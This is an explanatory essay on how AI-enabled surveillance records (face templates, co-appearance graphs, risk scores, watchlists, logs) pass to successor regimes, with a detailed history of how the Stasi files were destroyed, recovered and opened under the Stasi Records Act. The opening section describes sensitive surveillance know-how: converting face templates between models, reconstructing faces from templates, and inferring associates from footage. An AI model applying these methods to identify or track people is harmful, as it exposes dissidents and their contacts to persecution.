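# What happens to AI-enabled surveillance records when regimes change hands

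## What is handed over when a government that used AI surveillance falls?

A surveillance record is anything a state stores from watching people, such as raw footage, intercepted calls, files, scores and lists of suspects. When a government loses power, its records often survive. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, left more than a hundred kilometres of shelved files, as well as computer tapes, when the state collapsed in 1989 and 1990. Whoever controls the state next (the successor) also controls the remaining records and has to decide what to do with them.

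AI changes what records a fallen government leaves behind. Stasi officers wrote reports on people someone had decided to watch, but a camera network with face recognition can produce records about everyone who walks past. Software then uses those records to compute others, such as who was with whom and who deserves a closer look. This derived data can outlast the footage it came from, and different people may hold it.

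### One walk past one camera

In an invented case, Dorota works in a print shop. At ten past six on a Tuesday evening in autumn, she and her colleague Pavel walk under a police camera on their way to a tram stop. Her government watches its critics and will fall in the spring.

The first record is the video frame with her face in it. The police hold it on their own recorder or on servers rented from a cloud company. According to RCFL, the FBI's network of regional computer forensics laboratories, most video recorders save footage in the manufacturer's own format, which usually requires the manufacturer's playback software. Many recorders can also export to a common format, but SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, warns that people without specialist knowledge may degrade the picture or lose the metadata. Without the time and camera number, the frame still shows two people at a tram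 stop, but not which day they were there.

Frames also tend not to be kept for long. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, requires officers to delete camera footage within 31 days unless it is needed for an investigation, a complaint or an approved test. On that schedule, Dorota's frame would be gone long before spring, but what the software made from it might still exist.

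The software finds her face and crops it to a thumbnail that may be as small as 112 pixels square, and a neural network turns the thumbnail into a list of numbers. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes this process. The list, often 512 numbers long, is her biometric template, which the system uses to recognise her again. The police or their cloud host store it.

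Officially, a facial recognition template is no use without the program that made it. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), from the British Home Office, describes templates as proprietary to each algorithm, so staff have to make new ones from the original images if the algorithm changes. On that account, an archive containing only templates would become unusable when the software licence ended.

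Face templates made by one model can be converted so that another model's templates can be used to search them. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) ran the same photographs through separately trained models and tried to search one model's templates with another's. For three pairs of models built for faces, the right person ranked first in fewer than one search in a hundred. They then computed a single matrix W that brings the first model's templates as close as possible to the second model's templates of the same photographs. In the simplest version, W does little more than rotate the first set of templates onto the second. With this conversion, the right person ranked first in between 77 and almost 100 percent of searches, depending on the models and the photographs.

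The conversion also worked on people whose faces had played no part in learning it. In the smallest test, photographs of 350 people were enough. So a successor who has some photographs, and the old system's templates of those same photographs, could plausibly convert the templates of everyone else. (The searches covered a few thousand people at most; a national database would be harder.)

Faces can also be reconstructed from templates. The National Academies say templates are generally reversible, with some difficulty, and Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LBFTI*, rebuilt recognisable faces from them. Dorota cannot change her face as she would a password. Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem with iris scans of refugees in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, arguing that merely building a store of unchangeable identifiers for vulnerable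 people invites misuse.

The system then compares Dorota's template with templates from identity-card photographs and computes a similarity score, typically from the distance or the angle between the two lists of numbers. Her score exceeds the operator's threshold, so the system adds a row to the police database with her name, the camera, the time and the score. Anyone with access to the database can read the name, but the score is harder to interpret because each developer uses its own scale (the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 19,000) and none of these numbers is a probability. A judge who finds "0.83" beside Dorota's name ten years later cannot tell whether that was a strong match unless somebody kept the vendor's documentation.

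The row may also identify the wrong woman. The leading facial recognition algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots, but mugshots are posed, and accuracy falls sharply when the subject isn't cooperating or the light is poor. Criminal investigators often set no minimum similarity score and instead review a ranked list of candidates. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one face in a hundred and reviews 50, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

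The system also records that Pavel was standing next to Dorota. The Los Angeles Times (2023) described "co-appearance" software from Vintra, a Californian company. In one example, it takes a man in an office lobby, finds everyone who appeared within a few minutes of him over the past month, drops those who were near him only once or twice, and identifies a man who appeared 14 times. The German broadcaster DW has reported on a Chinese dashboard that automatically graphs who knows whom and how long they spend together. The security service or its software contractor would hold Dorota's graph. Each link in it is easy to read because it is little more than two names and a count.

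But a list of the people Dorota met need not exist at the handover. A manual from the video software company AxxonSoft describes a search that starts from an uploaded photograph of a person and finds the people who appeared with them in archived video. A successor with the old footage and similar software can work out whom Dorota met even if the old police never looked.

Another program computes a risk score, say 71, from the match, the link and whatever else the state has on her. Chinese authorities have sought software that does the groundwork for this. Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters analysis of 50 tenders for "one person, one file" systems, which sort images and data into a dossier for each individual. The security service's analysts hold the score, perhaps on a vendor's platform. Anyone can read the number, but it means almost nothing without the rule or model that produced it. Losing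 the software is sometimes a modest loss, because simple rules can survive on paper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that such rules, rather than machine-learned predictions, determined detentions in the policing platform used in Xinjiang. A score from a trained model is much harder to reconstruct, because doing so requires both the model and the data it was given that day.

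Dorota is on a watchlist because of the 71. The watchlist is a set of reference images against which the cameras check passers-by. The police hold it and often keep copies on equipment in the field. It is the easiest of her records to transfer because it consists of a photograph, a name and usually a reason for the listing, and any computer can open it unless the police encrypted the file. British Transport Police load their watchlist from an encrypted USB device and must delete it within 24 hours of an operation, but Dorota's police don't have to do either.

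Then an officer looks Dorota up, and the system logs the search. Immigration Enforcement's operating procedure requires operators to record their assessment of each alert, whether officers decided to approach the person, and what happened as a result. The log is unusual among these records because it describes the conduct of the police as well as Dorota's. It is mostly plain text, though user numbers mean little without a staff list. The agency holds the log, which is awkward because the log incriminates the agency. Even a complete log can be useless if the entries are too vague. Sania and colleagues point to investigations of Flock Safety, an American network of licence-plate cameras, where officers often gave reasons for their searches that were too vague to audit.

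Finally, a developer may retrain its recognition model on the footage. The National Academies note that developers rarely train on data from the place where a customer uses the system. But a cloud developer can do so if the images carry identity labels and the contract does not forbid it. The vendor then holds the retrained model, possibly in another country. Nobody can open the model and read what Dorota did on Tuesday, because it consists of numerical weights that do something only when software runs them. Deleting the footage does not change the weights.

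### Data without the system, and the system without data

Besides the data, a new government inherits the system that produced it, which includes people and paperwork as well as cameras and software. Immigration Enforcement staffs a single deployment with three levels of commander, trained operators, uniformed officers to approach people, and engineers on loan from a police force. A senior official has to authorise the deployment under existing law. Without the engineers and the licence, the cameras may keep filming while nobody receives an alert.

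Few people outside the agency would know the details that determine how much a successor government depends on the vendor. The Japanese company NEC supplies face recognition to two British police forces on different terms. Hertfordshire Constabulary runs it on a computer in a vehicle, with no outside connection, and NEC has no access to police data. At British Transport Police, engineers can ask NEC for remote support when something breaks. A new government could keep using the Hertfordshire system without telling anyone, at least until it failed. It would eventually want NEC's help with the British Transport Police system, and NEC could refuse. In a cloud system, the vendor also has the data, and only its contract with the customer limits what it does with them.

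A successor may get the data and no means of searching them, or a working network with empty disks, or both. Empty disks offer limited protection, because working cameras will start filling them again the same day. The handover also depends on who owns the system. One order can transfer a system that a single ministry runs. Flock Safety's customers, many of them businesses and homeowners' associations, own the footage their cameras collect, and Sania and colleagues argue that this dispersed ownership makes the network harder to dismantle.

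### How power changes hands

Control of a state can pass to a new regime by revolution, negotiation, coup, occupation or merger, and the way it passes affects which records the new regime receives. In a revolution, the old officers may have only days to wipe disks. They will probably start with whatever incriminates them, so Dorota's watchlist entry could survive even if the log of who searched for her is erased. A negotiated transition gives officers months to purge files or bargain over who will see them, and the cameras keep recording during that time.

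Coups disrupt access to surveillance records the least, because the new rulers often come from the security forces and already know the passwords. An occupying army brings its own analysts and can take copies abroad, where the country's later governments can't reach them. When two states merge, as East and West Germany did in 1990, one state's records come under laws written largely by the other's legislators.

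The winner of an ordinary election receives the data, staff, contracts and legal powers together, in working order. Elections therefore belong in the comparison, even though they are not changes of regime because the constitution and the civil service continue.

Once in control, a successor can use, conceal, destroy or disclose the records. Reuse means use by a new ruler or for a purpose other than the original one. Governments can combine these options, for instance by publishing the files on their enemies and concealing those on their friends. A government can later open an archive it has concealed, but nobody can take back a disclosure. Destruction is final only if no cloud host, vendor or foreign army has kept a copy.

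Much of the pressure to disclose comes from transitional justice, meaning the trials, truth commissions, vetting, compensation and opening of files that a society uses to deal with a past regime's abuses. Most of these need evidence, and the old security service's records are often the best available. Lustration means checking people in public office for past collaboration with a secret police, and excluding or exposing those found to have collaborated. It depends heavily on the files, because informants (private people who reported on others to the secret police) have strong reasons to deny what they did.

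Suppose an officer arrested Dorota in January, based on the 71, and beat her. After the government falls, she wants him tried. The log shows that he searched for her forty times without a case number, the watchlist entry shows who approved it, and the link to Pavel shows what he wanted. A prosecutor needs all of it. The same records contain her face, her route home and her friend's name, and they identify her as an enemy of people who may still live nearby or return to office. If the court removes everything that identifies her, the log no longer shows whom the officer was searching for. Destroying the records would make her harder to find, but it would also make it harder to convict him.

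## How did the East German secret police files survive the state that made them?

In the winter of 1989, East Germans had to decide whether to keep or destroy the records of their secret police, the Stasi, without a law on the subject. Most of the paper files survived because crowds entered Stasi buildings and then guarded them. Most of the computer data was destroyed because a body that included the regime's opponents voted to get rid of it. Some of the most sensitive records ended up abroad, where East Germans could not decide what happened to them.

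### From a name to a file

By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. The Soviet KGB had one for every 595. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka 2012), a survey of the Stasi's archives, puts the number of informants at 189,000, while *Stasi raus*, a collection of documents from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, puts it at about 180,000. The central card index covered some six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Some of these people had only a few pages from a routine security check, while others had files of more than a hundred volumes.

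The Stasi kept names and cases in separate indexes, so a clerk who saw only one could not work out who the informants were. The most important indexes, which carried the form numbers F 16 and F 22, appear throughout BStU's *Vierter Tätigkeitsbericht des Bundesbeauftragten für die Unterlagen des Staatssicherheitsdienstes* (1999), the fourth report of the office that became custodian of the records. An officer looking for someone began with F 16, which was sorted by real name. The card listed personal details and a registration number, but not whether the person was a target or an informant. The officer then looked up that number in F 22, which listed the type of case, the code name and the unit responsible, and from there could order the file.

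Anyone who inherits such a system needs both indexes. The German custodian used them so constantly that the cards' edges were fraying, and some of the registration numbers were fading, so it had filmed about 6.4 million cards by the end of 1998.

The Stasi adopted computers late and never fully replaced its file cards with them. Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi since 1957, told senior foreign intelligence officers in 1967 that he planned to install modern machines. The Stasi tested French computers, bought from Siemens, and later switched to East German models. According to *Section 10*, an exhibition guide from the Runde Ecke museum in the Stasi's old Leipzig headquarters, local offices rarely had computers, and their officers used file cards until the end.

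About 111 kilometres of Stasi paper survive. According to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, 51 kilometres came from the Stasi's own archives and 60 kilometres came unsorted from officers' rooms in 1990. So more than half had never reached the archive, and much of that was presumably still in use when the state collapsed.

### Destruction and occupation

On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, Mielke ordered local offices to thin out their stocks of internal regulations and move files to the regional headquarters, which were easier to defend. The order led officers to burn, shred, pulp and tear up paper with no common plan, and the Bundesarchiv still cannot say how much they destroyed. A surviving memo of 13 December from the department for passport control and tourism lists about 173 tonnes of material that paper mills had already destroyed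 and another 37 tonnes waiting to go. In Leipzig, officers had a machine that ground documents to pulp, and many files from local branches ended up on public rubbish dumps.

Archivists pieced together some of what officers had torn up, which gave them some idea of what the officers had wanted to destroy first. By 1999 they had rebuilt 204 informant files, mostly from two departments, compared with 21 files on people under surveillance checks and two larger surveillance cases. The BStU concluded that officers in those two departments were mainly trying to protect informants who were still active.

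Stasi officers had practical reasons to keep some of their files. Hans Modrow's new government renamed the Stasi the Office for National Security on 17 November 1989, and on 14 December it decided to replace that office with two smaller services. These were planned to have about 10,000 and 4,000 staff, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. The head of the Dresden office had already reported that 80 to 85 percent of his informants were willing to carry on, and that 80 to 100 of them were inside the new opposition movements, some in leading positions. The Leipzig office had filmed part of its active informants' reports and stored the film in waterproof containers so that it could revive the network later.

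This left the Stasi with no safe option. Any future secret service would need the files for its work, but they were also evidence against the existing one. Prosecutors might read the files if officers kept them, and people would see the smoke if officers burned them.

On the morning of 4 December, a Stasi officer confirmed on Berlin radio that the agency was destroying its files. A group of women in Erfurt went to the public prosecutor, and citizens then blocked the Stasi's regional headquarters and forced their way in. Others entered the offices in Suhl, Rostock and Leipzig the same day, and the occupations spread to every region within days.

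In most occupations of Stasi offices, a crowd gathered, the police and a prosecutor arrived, and the Stasi let in a few delegates. The prosecutor then sealed safes and archive rooms, and citizens stayed to keep watch. In Erfurt, a military prosecutor also sealed the computers and the equipment for tearing and burning paper.

The occupiers worked with the police and prosecutors, which helped keep the occupations peaceful. But these officials had served the same state, and the Bundesarchiv notes that such partnerships also gave people chances to go on destroying files. The occupiers also didn't know what to look for. When a prosecutor inspected an archive in Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz), staff first denied having any records on film, then admitted to having microfilm when he asked them to open a room. They also told him that nothing was stored on diskettes, which was harder to check by inspecting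 a room.

In Schmalkalden, a small town in the south-west, a crowd stormed the local Stasi office on 6 December and carried files into the street. Some ended up on factory noticeboards. The files survived the Stasi, but nothing protected the people named in them. The citizens' committee appealed for the files' return and promised that nobody would be prosecuted.

The government tried once more to have files destroyed legally. On 7 December Modrow ordered the destruction, under state supervision, of documents that the Stasi had had no right to create. That night the Central Round Table, a forum in which the old parties and the opposition jointly oversaw the government, called for all destruction to stop. Modrow withdrew the order the next day, after protests from many regions.

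The Berlin headquarters kept operating largely undisturbed for another six weeks. On 15 January 1990 delegates from the regional committees went in to negotiate while the opposition movement New Forum demonstrated outside. In the late afternoon the gates opened and thousands of people streamed in. The officers on duty did not resist, but they and their colleagues had been moving or destroying files since late November, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Sturm auf die Stasi-Zentrale (15. Januar 1990)*.

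Most of the work that followed was guard duty. Finding aids published by the Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft, which keeps papers of the East German opposition, describe night watches, gate checks and the sealing of about 3,000 rooms. The new citizens' committee chose David Gill, a 24-year-old theology student, as its coordinator.

The citizens who guarded the building could not run the archive on their own. In February the government set up a 261-person committee to dismantle the Stasi, and many members came from the state apparatus or the Stasi itself. A speaker in the Volkskammer (1990), East Germany's parliament, defended this by arguing that nobody could dissolve a secret service without help from people who knew how it worked. That was probably true, but it also meant that the new custodians had to trust former officers about what the records were and where to find them.

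### Whether to destroy the rest

The occupations stopped most of the uncontrolled burning but did not settle whether East Germany should keep the remaining files. The opposition had no common position at first, and the Stasi's leaders had tried to win it over to a "controlled" clean-up.

Danielson (2004), in *Privacy Rights and the Rights of Political Victims*, describes an official commission that wanted to destroy all the files, largely because it feared that West German intelligence and the CIA would exploit them. On this view, locking the files up would not be enough, because a foreign service might still get in. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA did obtain Stasi records during those months. Danielson adds that the argument also suited a fallen regime that wanted to hide what it had done.

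Others worried about revenge. The first freely elected prime minister warned that opening the files would lead to murder and manslaughter. People in both East and West thought a society with so much to rebuild could do without the burden of the files.

Some of the destruction still seems reasonable. In 1990 East Germany destroyed the card indexes that recorded who had entered and left the country. The Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents* describes this as consistent with accepted data protection rules, and any loss to victims seems unlikely to outweigh the intrusion of keeping everybody's travel history.

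People on the other side wanted to know what the Stasi had done to them. Someone who had lost a job or a university place might find the reason in a file, along with the name of the person who had informed on them. Courts would need evidence, historians would need sources, and voters would want to know whether candidates had been informants.

In March 1990 three cases showed what happened while the files existed but nobody had a right to see them. A political opponent accused the dissident Ralf Hirsch of working with the Stasi. Hirsch saw his documents, with great difficulty, and found them stamped "very uncooperative". An anonymous caller offered to sell another dissident, Bärbel Bohley, the file on her. Records showed that Wolfgang Schnur, a leading candidate in that month's election, had been an informant for years.

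I take Hirsch's case to be the most important of these for the argument about privacy.

Destroying his file would not have stopped the rumour, and it would have removed the only thing that could disprove it. Destroying the official records would not have helped Bohley either, if her caller really had her file.

The government that took office after the election still meant to keep the files only for legal proceedings. West Germany's federal archives favoured their usual thirty-year closure, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl opposed opening the files at all. In August 1990 the Volkskammer nevertheless passed, almost unanimously, a law giving people a right to see their own records. When the draft unification treaty left this law out, activists reoccupied the Stasi headquarters on 4 September and some went on hunger strike. Two weeks later the two governments added a clause committing the parliament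 of united Germany to take the matter up, and the Stasi Records Act followed in December 1991.

### The erased tapes

All of this came too late for most of the computer data. On 8 February 1990 the government had decided to gather the paper files in depots under citizens' control and to bar access except for criminal cases, but it did not keep the electronic records for a similar waiting period.

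Accounts differ on who ordered the destruction of the Stasi's electronic data carriers. Danielson names the Round Table, and Jedlitschka names a resolution of the Council of Ministers, the East German cabinet. The dates are consistent with both accounts, since the Round Table voted for the destruction on 19 February and the cabinet passed its resolution on 26 February. The Round Table oversaw the government but did not run it, so the cabinet's resolution most likely put the vote into effect. Opposition figures sat in both bodies by then, so this was not simply the old regime destroying evidence.

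The Round Table said it wanted to protect personal rights and prevent misuse of personal data. Those concerns apply more strongly to tapes than to paper, because one person can carry a reel of tape out of a building and a computer can sort its contents in ways that would take clerks months. But the paper index of six million people stayed where it was, so whoever controlled the building could still look up a name, though more slowly.

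On 23 February, between the two decisions, the HV A, the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, got permission to dissolve itself. This decision proved even more destructive, as the remaining staff destroyed almost all of the HV A's files. In its final report, dated June 1990, the HV A assured its political supervisors that nearly all the files, the computers and even the card index were gone, according to Baltic Worlds. The report was wrong about the card index and at least some of the computer data.

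Some people did not trust the decision to erase the electronic files. Danielson describes a secret and partly successful effort to copy them to diskettes before the official erasure. Jedlitschka credits civil rights activists with saving around 20,000 disks, tapes and other storage devices. In 1999, the BStU counted about 10,000 magnetic tapes and 883 magnetic disks, some of which other institutions had handed over between 1991 and 1993. Diskettes probably account for much of the difference between the two counts.

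### Eight years to read a database

The custodian had no mainframe to read the tapes on, so in August 1993 it arranged to use the East German army's former computer centre at Eggersdorf, near Berlin, which the West German armed forces had taken over. The centre still had working ESER machines, the Eastern bloc's standard mainframes.

Staff first checked whether each tape was physically readable and whether it held anything. By mid-1995 they had checked most of the tapes and chosen about 300 tapes and disks with usable files to copy into a format for ordinary PCs. The machines could read far more tapes, but staff couldn't interpret the output without the original software or documentation showing how each project had arranged its data. They never found a complete set of manuals.

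In August 1995 the custodian's staff identified a project called SIRA, the HV A's system for logging and retrieving intelligence, and soon matched more than 600 tapes and disks to it. Knowing which tapes belonged together allowed them to work out the structure. In 1998 they built a PC database with the same logical design as the mainframe original, and wrote programs to load five tapes and one disk into it. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), a record of a lecture on the Stasi's western spies, describes the SIRA material as left behind by accident and credits Stephan Konopatzky, who worked for the custodian, with the decoding.

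The largest recovered part of the database covers 1969 to 1987. It lists about 165,000 items of incoming intelligence and 20,000 outgoing reports. HV A staff tagged them using some 5,000 keywords, and the index of people contains about 30,000 names. An entry gives the sender, the source, the subject and a rating of how useful the item was. A researcher can therefore list what a particular spy delivered and how highly the HV A valued it.

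The database contains neither the documents, which the HV A probably destroyed, nor the spies' real names. SIRA lists its sources by registration number, and this part of it contains about 4,500 of them. In 1999 the custodian knew what many spies had delivered but not who most of them were.

### The copies abroad

The missing names were in the United States. The HV A had made a backup copy of its name and case indexes on microfilm, and the CIA had obtained it. Germans call this material Rosenholz, or Rosewood. Nobody has firmly established how the Americans got it. DW reported in 2003 that it came in 1992 from a KGB officer who had worked in East Berlin, while Jedlitschka dates the transfer to 1989 and 1990 and calls the route unclear.

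The German magazine *Focus* revealed the copy's existence in April 1998. The German government pressed for its return, and the CIA eventually handed over digital images of the cards, about 300,000 sets of data. Jedlitschka dates the handover to 2000 and 2001, but DW still described it as recent in July 2003, so it may have happened in stages.

With Rosenholz, researchers could follow the old route from a registration number in SIRA to the case card with that number, and then to any name cards that carried it too. The result still needed checking, because one case could involve several people. Müller-Enbergs (2005), in *Über die Kunst, DDR-Spione zu enttarnen*, estimates that the HV A had around 6,000 spies in West Germany, so most of the people in a set of 300,000 records cannot have been among them. The software that removed dirt from the card images and sharpened the characters also caused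 errors where the dirt lay on top of a letter or digit, and one wrong digit in a registration number can lead to the wrong person.

The combination has nonetheless proved useful. A later study of Stasi spying on the Bundestag, the German parliament, drew on both SIRA and Rosenholz.

Other copies had gone to Moscow well before the collapse, so no decision in East Berlin in 1990 could have erased them. The Stasi used a database to share information with the KGB about people including the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who later read his Stasi file and wrote a book about it. Danielson has no doubt that Russian intelligence still has access to the database. A protocol from March 1978, cited in a BStU guide to the Stasi's films, mentions eleven videotapes that the KGB had already received.

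Material kept turning up inside Germany as well. In 2005 the custodian recovered 382 audio recordings and 690 videotapes from a studio at a former HV A training site at Gosen, near Berlin. Nobody had checked the studio since it closed. By 2012 such finds and returns totalled nearly five kilometres of records.

### Sixteen thousand bags

Officers tore documents by hand and bagged the pieces to destroy later, but the occupations interrupted them. About 16,000 of these bags survived. A few thousand others held paper shredded by machine into tiny pieces, which the custodian destroyed in 1991 after inspecting them.

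Reconstruction by hand began in 1995. Around 40 staff on loan from the federal refugee office sorted the pieces, laid them out and glued the matching ones together. By May 1999 they had restored 371,555 sheets from 165 bags. The total is now 1.7 million pages from 600 bags. According to Jedlitschka, a quarter of the restored documents supplied missing parts of files that had otherwise survived. Others deal with the persecution of dissidents, doping in sport and a West German terrorist who had gone into hiding.

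In 2007 the government commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Systems and Design Technology to reassemble the torn files by computer. Its software compared scanned fragments by features such as shape, colour and writing. By 2013 the institute had shown that the method worked in principle, but it never reached the target of reconstructing at least 80 percent automatically. Scanning stopped in 2014 and reassembly in 2016. The pilot restored about 91,000 pages from 23 bags and cost around €6.5 million, or roughly €71 a page.

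That price includes the cost of inventing the system, so a finished version should be cheaper. It would have to be much cheaper, because the Bundesarchiv estimates that 40 to 55 million pages remain, which at €71 each would cost between €2.9 billion and €3.9 billion.

Restoring the torn pages by hand is slow. Staff restored 1.7 million pages between 1995 and the early 2020s, or about 63,000 a year. At that rate, the remaining pages would take between 630 and 870 years. The 40-person team of the late 1990s restored around 93,000 pages a year, but even at that pace the work would take more than four centuries. Finishing within 20 years would require between 860 and 1,200 people, each working as fast as the members of that team. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the staff choose pages torn into halves or quarters and leave the smaller pieces for later.

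When the Bundesarchiv took over the records in June 2021, reconstruction became one of its legal duties. It has since asked the federal procurement office to end the Fraunhofer contract and plans to write new requirements and survey the market for other suppliers. It has not named a new contractor, and its staff still piece pages together by hand.

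## How did Germany open the files while protecting the people in them?

The Stasi Records Act of December 1991 lets people read what the Stasi collected about them and, in many cases, learn who informed on them. Archive staff first redact information about other victims on the same pages. The Act sorts everyone named in a file into classes with different rights, and it gives informants much less protection than the people they reported on.

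### Two plans for the files

In the summer of 1990, the West German government and the East German parliament wanted nearly opposite things. West Germany planned to move the files into its Federal Archives, apply the usual thirty-year closure, and let government agencies keep privileged access. Danielson notes that personal files typically stayed closed until thirty years after the person's death, which would have been too late for the people who most wanted to read them.

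Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government also favoured destroying a large part of the files, according to *Commissioner for the Stasi Files* (Legner, 2003), a study by a journalist who had been the archive's spokesman. The government had reason to be nervous, because in May 1990 the magazine *Quick* began printing the contents of phone calls between West German politicians that the Stasi had tapped. Other transcripts had reached West German counterintelligence, and the government ordered them destroyed.

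The law that the East German parliament passed on 24 August gave victims access to the files without opening them to everyone, and it set up commissioners to look after the central and regional archives. The deputies had followed West Germany's debate about data protection, including a Constitutional Court ruling on the national census, and had consulted specialists in West Berlin.

When the draft unification treaty left out this law, the activists who reoccupied the Stasi headquarters in September wanted both access to the files and a way to keep them from intelligence services. One of them, Wolfram Kempe, later argued that secrecy would have let any service blackmail informants into working for it. That seems right, since a threat to expose an informant works only while the name is secret.

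The occupiers probably numbered only a few dozen, and they stayed until 28 September. The clause they won covered people's access to their own files, the privacy of others named in them, and limits on their use by intelligence services. Joachim Gauck, a pastor from Rostock who had championed open files in the East German parliament, took charge of the records at unification on 3 October. The Bundestag passed the full Act the following year by an overwhelming majority.

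### Who may see what

The *Stasi Files Act* (1991), cited here in an official English translation that includes amendments up to 1998, forbids every use of the records that it does not expressly permit. It has four aims: to let people find out how the Stasi influenced their lives, to protect them from harm to their privacy when others use the files, to support the historical, political and legal examination of the Stasi, and to give public and private bodies the information they need for the purposes the Act allows. The first two aims conflict whenever a page about one person mentions another.

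The Act deals with this conflict by defining four classes of person.

| Class | Who belongs to it | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| People spied on | Anyone about whom the Stasi deliberately gathered information, secretly or not | The files on them, without other victims' details, and the real names behind code names |
| Third parties | Other people about whom the Stasi collected information | The same, if they can help staff find the passage and the effort is proportionate |
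| Staff and informants | Full-time officers, and people who agreed to supply information | Their own personnel files, and their reports on others only for a legitimate reason |
| Beneficiaries | People the Stasi substantially helped or shielded from prosecution, or who committed crimes with its knowledge | Their own files, unless a ministry declares an overriding public interest in secrecy |

Archivists have to decide a person's class separately for each piece of information, according to why the Stasi recorded it, because many people belonged to more than one class. If the Stasi opened a man's letters and later recruited him to report on his colleagues, he has a victim's rights over the letters and an informant's rights over the reports.

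Redaction protects third parties and people who were spied on, but not officers or informants. Staff black out the protected details on copies and cover them with paper on originals. They may show an original that contains other victims' details only if those people agree, or if separating the details would take unreasonable effort and nobody seems to have an overriding interest in secrecy.

A reader who finds a code name can then ask whose it was. Under section 13(5), the archive must give the real names of informants and their officers if the records clearly identify them, even when the informant wants to stay anonymous. The same applies to someone who was never an informant but sent the Stasi a written denunciation that could have harmed the reader. The archive does not name people who were under 18 at the time.

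Applicants cannot do this work themselves, because the Act excludes the Stasi's search aids from the right of inspection. If the file is missing or too hard to find, they may get copies of index cards about themselves. Anyone who publishes personal details about victims or third parties from the protected records without consent faces up to three years in prison.

The Act once planned to let victims ask archive staff, from January 1999, to make their data anonymous in the original records, or to destroy the records if that was impossible. It made exceptions for evidence, for historical research, and for pages on which other victims appeared and did not agree to destruction. Parliament has since repealed that section, and the current text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Unterlagen des Staatssicherheitsdienstes der ehemaligen Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (1991), marks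 it as dropped. The repeal reduced victims' control over their records, but it also means that one victim can no longer remove a page that another might need.

### One page and three applicants

Suppose Renate, a teacher in Halle, applies in 1984 to leave for West Germany, and the Stasi opens a file on her. Her colleague Jürgen informs on her under the code name "Linde". He reports that Renate has had a visitor from Hanover and that her neighbour, Frau Albrecht, has started drinking. His Stasi officer records both facts on the same page.

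In 1993 Renate asks to see her file. She has to prove her identity but doesn't have to give a reason. An archivist finds the file through the name index, reads the page before she does and covers the sentence about drinking. Renate reads about her own visitor and learns that the source was "Linde". She asks who Linde was, and the archive gives her Jürgen's name and the name of the officer who ran him.

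Frau Albrecht has a harder time. The Stasi was not interested in her and may never have made a card in her name, so she has to give the archivists other details to search by, such as Renate's name and address. She can do that only if she already suspects that a file on Renate mentions her. If the archivists find the page, she sees the sentence about her drinking but not the one about the visitor. She can also ask who "Linde" was.

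Jürgen may read his personnel file, which might contain his agreement to inform, his payments and his officer's opinion of him. In his copies, staff black out the details of people he reported on. He can't reread his report on Renate just out of curiosity. If he loses his job and goes to court, he may have a legitimate reason to see the report, but the archive must still weigh Renate's interest in keeping it secret.

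If the Stasi had opened Jürgen's post in 1982 because it thought he wanted to leave the country, he could read the file pages about it as a victim and ask who had reported him, but not if it had opened the post only to check whether he was a reliable informant.

Covering a name is often not enough. Renate knows who lived next door, so the archivist also has to hide anything that points to a neighbour. Married couples caused a similar problem in the early years. Some read their files together and found facts they had kept from each other, so the archive stopped letting two people read together.

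### Employers, prosecutors and spies

Renate's school authority can ask about Jürgen too. In the 1990s the Act allowed checks on anyone in the public service, as well as on ministers, members of parliament, lawyers and some company managers. The archive had to confirm that each request served a permitted purpose. It then reported how and for how long the person had worked for the Stasi, whether they were paid and, if the file showed it, why they did it. It attached copies of selected documents. The employer decided what to do and was supposed to weigh the case itself.

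The archive could not report people who had signed an agreement to inform but never supplied anything. From August 1998, in checks for many posts, it also stopped reporting informants if the files showed no sign of activity after 1975, unless they had committed a crime or violated human rights. These rules spared minor and long-past cases. But files often contain little evidence of how much choice someone had, and Legner points out that staff had to follow a standard form and could not add their own considerations.

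The Act originally allowed this vetting for fifteen years. Parliament has since extended it to the end of 2030, but for a shorter list that includes members of government and parliament, judges and senior public employees. An ordinary teacher would now face a check only if facts justified suspicion.

The Act also bars anyone from using what the Stasi learned by spying on Renate to her disadvantage, with a few exceptions. Her file may be used against her if it shows that she made a false statement in a compensation claim, for example, and the police may use it against her in the prosecution of serious crimes such as murder and hostage-taking. Stasi files had already proved useful to prosecutors in 1990, before the Act existed, when East Germany gave West German investigators files that led to the arrest of several former members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group.

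Intelligence services face a stricter rule under section 25. They may not use records containing personal data about people spied on or third parties, nor may anyone else do so on their behalf. German services also had to surrender any files they held on victims, without keeping copies. There are exceptions for protecting the staff of German and allied services and for catching the staff of other services. The interior minister can order the archive to hand over such records and keep no copy, if leaving them there would harm the country and a parliamentary control committee agrees.

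This protects Renate much better than Jürgen. A German or allied service may use a record about him if it contains no victims' data and concerns espionage, terrorism or violent extremism. But the service would have little to blackmail him with once Renate knew his name.

### The commissioner

A law like this needs a custodian who will refuse improper requests, including those from the government. From 1991 to 2021, the custodian was a federal commissioner with their own agency. The Bundestag elected the commissioner for five years, renewable once, and the government could seek the commissioner's dismissal only on grounds that would justify dismissing a judge. Gauck was the first, and Marianne Birthler, another former East German activist, followed him in 2000.

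The agency's independence was limited because it came under the interior ministry, which influenced senior appointments and proposed the budget. But only the whole cabinet could overrule the commissioner's substantive decisions, and Legner reports that it had never done so by 2003.

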